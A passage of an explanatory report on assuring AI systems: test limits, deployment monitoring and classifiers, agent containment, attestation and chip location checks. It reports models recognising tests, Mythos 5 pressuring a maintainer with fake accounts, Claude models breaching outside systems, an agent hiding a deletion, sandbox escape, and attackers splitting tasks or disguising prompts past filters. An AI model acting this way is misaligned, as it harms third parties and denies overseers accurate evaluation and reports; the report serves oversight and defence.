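Yet aircraft do get certified, and their safety record supports the practice. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that engineers also examine the design and construction closely enough to become, say, 95 percent confident that the system contains no relevant faults. Given that confidence, a test with no failures supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. Ten thousand hours of testing can then justify 100,000 hours of operation, which may cover the first year, when few aircraft are flying. That year's experience then supports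 the prediction for the next year.

A safety case for an AI system also combines several kinds of evidence, so testing can be useful even if it cannot prove enough on its own. Clymer and colleagues combine test results with estimates of attackers' patience and a promise to respond. They claim only that the risk will stay below a threshold for the coming month, not that their assistant fails less than once in a billion requests.

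The reply is sound, but AI developers lack the main basis for trusting aircraft, which is understanding the system well enough to be confident that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for a machine-learning model, because its behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are opaque. They would rather put simpler, well-understood systems around the model to keep it in check, and base the confidence on those.

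### When a model suspects a test

Relying on any test result means assuming that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues defended this assumption in their misuse case by arguing that even a model with bad goals of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices cause mass harm, and that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing.

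The second reason has become weaker because models now distinguish tests from real use more often, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found. AISI's pre-release tests also indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Testers have less usable evidence when a model suspects a test, because they can't assume it is behaving as it otherwise would. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 percent. If it suspected a test in 900 of those runs, and the testers trust only the other 100, the bound rises to about 3 percent. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 100 runs without saying so. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more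 common than the company believes.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during tests built by an outside partner. The instructions had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

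*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such behaviour can be excused because the model thought nobody real was involved. The researchers recreated AISI's evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

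Test awareness therefore weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. It also leaves the cause of an improvement uncertain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether better training or test awareness was responsible. Either could also explain why Mythos 5.2 was less likely to leave its sandbox.

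More realistic tests might settle the matter, but they can be dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its testing only once it had restricted internet access and begun to monitor runs in real time. The other source of evidence is a model's behaviour in ordinary use, where it is less likely to identify its situation as a test.

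## What can monitoring catch while a system is in use?

A company that monitors a system in use sees real requests, so it no longer has to guess how attackers will write, but it does not know which of its users are attackers. A hosted service therefore puts each request through several checks. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists automated classifiers, blocklists, comparison with known illegal files, user reports and staff review.

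### One request, step by step

Suppose that a user asks a hosted assistant for a program that copies the passwords saved in a web browser. A thief could use it, and so could a penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. (The service described here is a composite, since companies combine the checks differently.)

The company may know the account's email address, payment card and rough location, and it may require proof of identity for sensitive uses, but none of this shows who is typing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacker's traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. A reseller used another account to relay requests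 from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One criminal defeated identity checks at other services by luring victims to a lookalike site, letting them complete a genuine check, and taking over the verified session.

An input filter scores the text of a request. If the company has chosen to block password-stealing code, the filter should catch a direct request for it but may miss a disguised one.

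If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, because developers train models to decline harmful tasks. Unlike a filter that scores one message, the model works from the whole conversation, but that includes any false explanation the user has given. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance tools, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller sessions.

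An output filter checks an answer while the model is writing it and can stop the model partway through. The filter catches some harmful answers to innocent-looking questions, but it may miss an answer written in code words that make sense only alongside the question.

The company stores the exchange in a log. Like Malta's forensic node, the log does not prevent misuse, but it gives investigators a record to examine. Some customers use the model under zero data retention, which means the company does not keep the content, so investigators have much less evidence.

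Account-level review looks for patterns across many exchanges. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports, which revealed a much larger covert operation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic ranks accounts for attention. It adds up scores for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. It doesn't multiply them because someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero.

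A human investigator can consider information that a filter never receives, such as whether the penetration tester's employer exists, but investigators are scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages.

When monitoring flags a user, the company must decide whether to suspend the account and whether to call the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, and in February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

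OpenAI had detected the account eight months before the attack but did not refer it. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for referral required. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would now refer the account. After the killer's name became public, it also discovered a second account that its system for spotting returning offenders had missed.

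A referral from OpenAI led to an arrest in Florida. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026), a man began telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026 and was soon threatening to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI tipped off the FBI, police arrested him in May, and he pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August.

### Projects cut into harmless pieces

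The thief could also ask for the password program one harmless-looking component at a time. Anthropic's cases include several projects split up this way. A weapons cell in Yemen spread work on missile guidance software over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and complete tender documents. Each task was ordinary, but together they formed a scheme to get around European trade controls. Account-level review can piece such a project together if the user stays on one account and the company keeps the content of the sessions.

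A company that monitors only its own model cannot piece together an operation that is split between several companies. For example, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as people. Claude wrote the conversations, another developer's model suggested replies to the studio's human workers, and an image model made the portraits. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any one exchange.

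A platform serving virologists automatically sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic's filter had blocked the platform's requests for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, yet the research continued. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers only after an investigation, which is too late to stop the first requests.

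### A hundred requests in ten million

False alarms outnumber true ones by even more when malicious requests are rarer than in the earlier weapons filter example. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, a tenth of the share in that example. Its filter catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
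- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

About one alarm in a thousand is genuine. An employee who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than four years to review them all. Improving the catch rate would hardly help, because catching every case of misuse would add only one true alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would remove 90,000 false alarms.

A second filter is the usual way to do that. If it has the same error rates and examines only what the first one flagged, it flags 98 malicious requests and 1,000 innocent ones, so about one alarm in eleven is genuine. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. Two filters built alike will tend to flag the same innocent requests, such as questions about chemistry homework, and the second will then remove far fewer false alarms.

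Evidence about accounts can help even more. Suppose the innocent requests come from a million users who send ten each, and the malicious ones from five users who send twenty each. The company investigates any account with at least four flags. It will almost certainly catch all five attackers and, if false alarms fall at random, investigate only about two innocent users.

Some users will get more false alarms than others, though. If 1,000 of those users are penetration testers and the filter flags 30 percent of what they ask, about 350 of them will reach four flags. This is one reason to check identities in advance. Anthropic has a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using its models for work that its filters would otherwise block. The attackers can also spread their 100 requests over 100 accounts, so that none of the accounts reaches four flags.

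### What deployed filters achieve

Anthropic has published measurements of its constitutional classifiers, filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a written description of what is allowed and what is forbidden. The original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), used one filter to screen the request and another to screen the answer as it appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor, reports that the original design refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and added 23 percent to the computation required.

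The first stage of the new system is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally while writing. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, the system runs a separate classifier on the question and answer together and combines the two scores. A second score is useful only if it is partly independent of the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores overlapped less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

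The system ran alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic for refusal. At those rates, 10 million requests would lead to 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 refusals. Some of those refusals would be correct, so at most 0.05 percent of requests would be wrongly refused.

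The table compares four versions. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, as rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
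| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear. The evidence on missed cases is weaker because it depends on so few breaches. If the final version were no better than the older design, 198,000 independent attempts would still produce at most one breach about 12 percent of the time. If it were only as good as the two versions in between, this would happen nearly half the time. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, one method that worked on all eight questions, for either two-stage version. However, experts outside the programme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

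Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised the questions and answers of a hard science exam in two of the ways attackers do, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one disguise and 32 percent with the other. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the score less.

These figures cover only attacks that the testers knew about. In real use, missed cases go unrecorded, so the true miss rate is unknown. The filters also cover a narrow subject. Anthropic reports that two researchers redesigning toxins under state-backed programmes worked largely unimpeded, because the company had built its filter to keep novices away from known weapons. The same work could produce painkillers or poisons, and Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot tell which the user wants.

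Known material is easier to detect. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against the digital fingerprints of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier for new ones.

### How far the activity had gone

Developers' threat reports show that monitoring often catches misuse late. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. It had already stolen data and had probably passed its continuing access to other teams.

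The group told Claude that it worked for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Its software divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. Claude's unreliability also slowed the attackers, since it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

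Counting the attack techniques each account used would not have singled out the espionage group. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse and found that the typical account used 16 recognised techniques. The espionage group used 30, but dozens of accounts with medium risk scores used about as many. The group stood out because its software chained the steps together with little human involvement, and Anthropic is now developing ways to detect that.

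The 2026 cases had reached different stages. The cell in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that did not need Claude. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for monitoring some 25 million SIM cards. The platform was already running on local servers with a local model, so banning the consultant stopped further design work but left the platform in operation. The dating apps had used AI personas to chat with at least 25,000 people within two weeks. Some criminals went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, so even a daily review of accounts could come too late.

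In other cases, the misuse had done less damage. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank whose material was already public but seemed to have reached relatively few people. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's filter blocked the original requests and the company banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days.

A threat report contains only what the company found and chose to publish, and Anthropic says the cases it reports are not typical. These cases show that monitoring can interrupt serious operations, but not what share of them it interrupts.

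### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

With dangerous operation, the user's intent matters less and the system's speed matters more. The coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds was removing nearly 480 a second, so if a monitor had halted it after five seconds, it would still have deleted about 2,400.

Restricting what an agent can do is therefore safer. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes the best current practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. The software around the model makes this possible. To delete a file, for example, a model must send a request to a program called an agent wrapper, which runs the command and returns the result.

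The owner can set the wrapper to refuse certain commands regardless of why the model issues them. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a live database but change only a copy, or it might need a person's approval before deleting anything. Such limits do not depend on spotting bad intent, so they also help when a malicious email has tricked the agent. They are hard to set well when one tool can run any command on the computer, and each approval uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

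An action log should record each command, when it ran and what it changed. The wrapper should write the log, because an agent may leave things out of its own account. In Gray Swan's test, an agent deleted another team's file and did not report it. Developers also monitor the agents they use internally, and in 2026 outside testers found gaps in one laboratory's internal monitoring.

Closing an agent's window isn't enough to stop it, because commands already under way and other agents it has started may continue. The owner also needs to end those processes and cancel the passwords and keys they were using.

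The owner can then use the log to work out what to reverse. Backups and earlier versions can restore files, and recovery is simple if the system keeps deleted items for a few days. The backups must be out of the agent's reach. In one misuse case that Anthropic reported, an intruder tampered with the victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back.

Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can make a recipient forget an email or a leaked trade secret, and a bank may not recover a payment once the recipient has moved the money. A machine that an agent controls may injure someone. The only useful check on these actions is one made beforehand, either by requiring a person's approval or by adding a delay during which someone can cancel.

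### Privacy and wrongful suspension

The company in the earlier example has to scan 10 million requests to find 100 malicious ones, and nearly all of them come from people who have done nothing wrong. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Rescorla points out that anyone who uses a hosted model must send data to the provider and trust it not to misuse that data. Governments can also ask for whatever the provider keeps. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests.

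One reply is that software does nearly all the reading. If a filter flags 0.05 percent of traffic, employees have no reason to read the other 99.95 percent. This reduces the intrusion, but users still have to trust the company to let employees read only what the filter flags.

In privacy-preserving analysis, a program summarises conversations, removes identifying details and groups similar summaries, so staff see only patterns shared by many users. Staff can discover a new kind of fraud this way without reading anyone's messages. But to ban the fraudster, they have to go back to an individual account, so the method is better suited to research than to enforcement.

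Keeping no content gives users the most protection, including those who are attackers. The chikungunya platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide what its customers were doing, and Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires keeping some data and checking who the user is. That is reasonable for a capability that could contribute to mass deaths, but it would be much harder to justify for every private conversation, such as one about a divorce.

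Mistakes matter more when they lead to police referrals. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people discuss violence for fictional, historical and personal reasons as well as dangerous ones. Looser criteria might have helped in Tumbler Ridge, but they will also send police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Outsiders cannot judge whether the new threshold is right without knowing how many of the referrals involved a real danger. OpenAI plans to start regular reports in early 2027.

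Users whose accounts are banned can appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). It received 398,000 appeals in the 2026 period and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded.

Those 42,000 are only 0.4 percent of the bans, but the number of wrongful bans is probably higher. Some innocent users will not have known they could appeal, or will have moved to another service instead. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is surely too high, because fraudsters with hundreds of fake accounts have little reason to appeal each ban. A company could narrow the range by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

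## Can outsiders verify which model is running, and where?

Outsiders get most test results and monitoring figures from the developer, which is often the only party that can see what its servers are running. A regulator that has read a good test report may want proof that the public is now using the model that was tested. A customer who pays for a large model may suspect the host of running a smaller, cheaper one. A government that restricts exports of AI chips wants to know which country each chip is in.

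Full inspection would settle these questions, but developers will not share weights that competitors could copy, and auditors will not share test questions that developers could train on. Cryptographers and chip designers have therefore looked for ways to prove a single fact while keeping the rest secret.

### Fingerprints and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to build a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of the model that testers examined without revealing the weights. Anyone who later receives a copy can compute its hash to check whether it is the same file.

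A hash does not show who made the file, so the developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The person checking has to trust that the public key is the developer's and that nobody has stolen the private one. Developers including the chipmaker NVIDIA already sign some of the models they release for download. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a common format for model signatures in 2025.

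Neither tool helps much with a hosted chatbot, because the public never receives the file. The developer could publish one model's hash and run another model. A hash of the weights also leaves out everything else in the product, such as filters and settings. If Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, which differ in their safeguards, run from the same weights, their weight hashes match, and a regulator would need hashes of the filters and settings too to tell which product was running.

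### Attestation from protected hardware

To check a hosted model, outsiders need evidence from the server. Many modern processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that encrypts its memory and shuts out even the machine's owner. When the area starts, the chip hashes the software in it and signs the hashes with a built-in manufacturer's key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The signed statement is called an attestation. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hashes with those of software that experts have inspected.

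Attestation is in commercial use. Apple's devices send AI requests to its Private Cloud Compute servers only if the servers can attest that they are running software that Apple has published for inspection.

A valid attestation proves which software the chip's protected area loaded, if the chip's maker is honest and the protection holds. Researchers have broken several such areas, for instance by using information that leaks from a running chip or by interfering with its memory. Because the attestation identifies the version of the protected software, a verifier can reject versions with known faults, but not versions whose faults only an attacker knows.

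### An audit that neither side can see into

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use protected hardware to link a test result to the model that the public later uses. The process runs as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the code that will run them.
2. The protected area starts, creates an encryption key and issues an attestation. The developer and the auditor can now check that they are about to send their secrets to the approved software.
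3. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. Neither can read what the other sent.
4. The area runs the test and releases only an overall score. An attestation ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and goes into a public log.
5. When somebody uses the service later, another protected area loads the model, compares its hash with the log and refuses to run if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that ties it to the audited model and its score.

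The last step, which so far exists only as a prototype, prevents a developer from having one model tested and serving another. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, in Amazon's protected hardware with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The protected area roughly doubled the cost. Most of the remaining increase came from using general-purpose processors, and the researchers think AI chips with protected areas could cut the overhead to about five times.

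Memory limits also forced the researchers to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge exam, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9 percent on the AI chip, though part of that gap came from other differences in the set-up. The protocol lets a developer have a compressed version audited and then deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed version was made from the full one. The attestation doesn't prove that the two behave alike, so a regulator worried that a model could help someone build weapons might get a certified score only for the less capable version.

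Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would let each party rely on the vendor it trusts, but it would also give an attacker more places to steal the weights and the questions, because compromising one chip would be enough.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip's maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it can then supply a proof that a model with the committed weights gives that answer to that request. The verifier checks the proof without seeing any weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier also compares the commitment with the identity of the model that the developer announced, because a valid proof about an untested model would be useless to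 a regulator.

The obstacle is computing time. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion weights. Another, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove each pass through a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. *DiFR* calls such methods impractical for production.

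Proofs have since become faster, although the measurements are not strictly comparable. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model processing a 512-token passage, or about a quarter of a second per token. Increasing model size about 100-fold made proving take only about eight times as long. *NanoZK* proves each layer of a network separately, so a developer with enough machines can prove the layers in parallel and wait only for the slowest one, though this does not reduce the total computation.

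A regulator could demand proofs for only a random sample of a developer's answers. Suppose the developer commits to each answer when giving it, and the regulator later picks 300 at random to be proved. If the developer had used a different model for 1 percent of answers, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At the speed reported in *zkLLMPoT*, proofs for 300 answers of 512 tokens would take about 11 hours. That is practical for a small model, but the leading hosted models are much larger, and for them the method remains a research prototype.

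*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster scheme. The developer commits to every intermediate value in the computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network, which the verifier can check in about 12 milliseconds. In the same comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for the model. But the faster proof discloses the weights on that path, and checking one path can miss a discrepancy elsewhere.

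### Locating a chip by timing its reply

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, satellite positioning is a poor way to find smuggled chips because the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre and an owner can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

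IAPS favours a timed challenge instead. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its built-in key, and the server measures the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds sets a limit:

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If a chip replies to a server's signal within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. If the signal went through optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, the limit is 1,000 kilometres. Measurements from several servers give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. An owner can make a nearby chip look distant by delaying its reply, but cannot make a distant chip reply sooner than the speed of light allows.

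Signals take indirect routes, which can make a chip seem farther away than it is. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres, though the cities are only about 7,500 kilometres apart. Under the strict speed-of-light limit, IAPS expects an honest owner's chip to seem too far away to confirm in perhaps more than half of cases. Using a limit based on typical internet speeds confirms more honest owners' chips, but an owner with an unusually fast private connection can make a chip seem closer than it is.

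Estimates of how accurately a chip can be located vary with the method and with what they measure. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for compulsory checks, gives a median of about 60 miles. Either is usually accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not near a border. IAPS gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Gdansk, Poland, but is actually about 100 kilometres away in Kaliningrad, Russia.

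The timing locates whatever device holds the key, which may not be the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. A smuggler could then leave the key on a small device in Malaysia and run the chip in China. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its distinctive physical properties instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small tests.

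Even so, timed checks compare well with the alternatives. One of CSET's researchers told Tavenner that they had judged only timed checks and physical inspections to be accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks did. Engineers have demonstrated timed checks on NVIDIA's H100 chips, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports.

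### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA already sells to many of these data centres, so its own software is the quickest way to introduce such checks. In December 2025 it announced an optional monitoring service for customers, now called Fleet Intelligence. The service can infer which country a chip is in from signal delays, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. It covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. NVIDIA gave no starting date and, as Voltgrid News notes, did not explain what would happen to a company that refused.

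A smuggler has no reason to install the software, so the useful signal is often a chip's failure to report. Detecting that failure requires a register of who bought each chip and where it should be. IAPS recommends combining such a register with timed checks.

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By 9 December 2026, the House had put the Act into its final version of the annual defence bill. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

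The Act's effect would depend on which methods the department accepts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version, allowed timed checks and on-site audits, but also periodic certification by an American company that controls the chips. CSET found that inventory tools were not secure enough, so a company could comply by using a method that a determined smuggler can defeat. Amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required chips to have a location mechanism before export, starting within a year of enactment. This requirement would do little about chips already smuggled.

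The industry disputes that the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could implement the checks. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) reports his account but notes that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for confirmation. NVIDIA's decision to require its own location software makes it harder to argue that the mandates are infeasible, at least for newer chips.

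### Checking how a company trained a model

If two countries agreed to limit the largest training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The company would keep a record of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

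An inspector would take snapshots from a random sample of chips and ask the company to account for them. To test the account, the inspector would repeat short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, and check whether one saved version of the model leads to the next. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results will not match exactly, and the inspector has to allow for small differences without allowing ones large enough to hide cheating.

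Sampling makes this less work than it sounds. Suppose, using invented figures, a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who checks 3,000 chips at random has about a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one of the 1,000, assuming each chip used in the run has saved a usable snapshot. But if the country smuggled in the 1,000 chips and never registered them, sampling registered chips will not find them. Shavit therefore also wanted to monitor the supply of chips, and location checks would help with that.

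Later proposals try to rely less on company records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor what the chip does and enforce agreed rules. Outsiders could inspect the design, but they would have to trust that the factory followed it and that the enclosure could resist tampering by a government with a well-equipped laboratory.

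*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking, so that a state need not rely on a single device. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The technical layers still need substantial research. Zero-knowledge proofs are not yet a substitute, because at the speed reported in *zkLLMPoT*, a single prover would need about 8,000 years to prove just the forward passes of a training run on a trillion tokens.

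### Identity, place and process

These methods can establish which model is running, where a chip is, or how a company trained a model, but they can't show that the model is harmless. The protocol from Schnabl and colleagues would certify a bad score as reliably as a good one, and if the test was badly designed, the attestation would prove only that the developer ran it.

These checks show even less about the user. The fraudster who used a certified writing assistant to produce a thousand false payment letters would get the same letters from an attested assistant, along with proof of which model wrote them. That proof might help investigators, but it would not protect the building company's clients.

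Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A timed check would produce the same result in both cases. A developer in China can also rent chips abroad without smuggling any, so the US government has separate rules on remote access that require cloud companies to know their customers.

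Within those limits, the methods still support other parts of an assurance system. A safety case, for example, depends on the claim that the model and safeguards in use are the ones that were tested. Attestation could provide evidence for that claim, so outsiders would not have to rely on the developer's word.

### Who would control the checks

A chip that reports its position could give its manufacturer, or a government, a map of other countries' data centres. The same mechanism could later be used to switch them off. IAPS addresses the first concern by having owners prove an approximate location themselves, which gives regulators no way to monitor a chip unilaterally. NVIDIA's service instead uses software on the customer's machines to stream data to NVIDIA's cloud, so customers have to trust NVIDIA with more than a location.

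CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, says the Act explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring one. NVIDIA says its chips have no kill switches, and it has commercial reasons to keep it that way. Some supporters of location checks would go further than checking location. IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips whose location nobody can verify, and Foster plans a bill next year that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect.

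A false alarm wastes an official's time if it only prompts an investigation, but it could do far more harm if it shut chips down automatically. A later plan, which builds on the IAPS report and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days, and would allow automatic penalties only after the system had been thoroughly validated. Without that validation, a rerouted internet cable could shut down a hospital's computers in a country where the chips were legal.

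## Can AI-made content be traced to its source?

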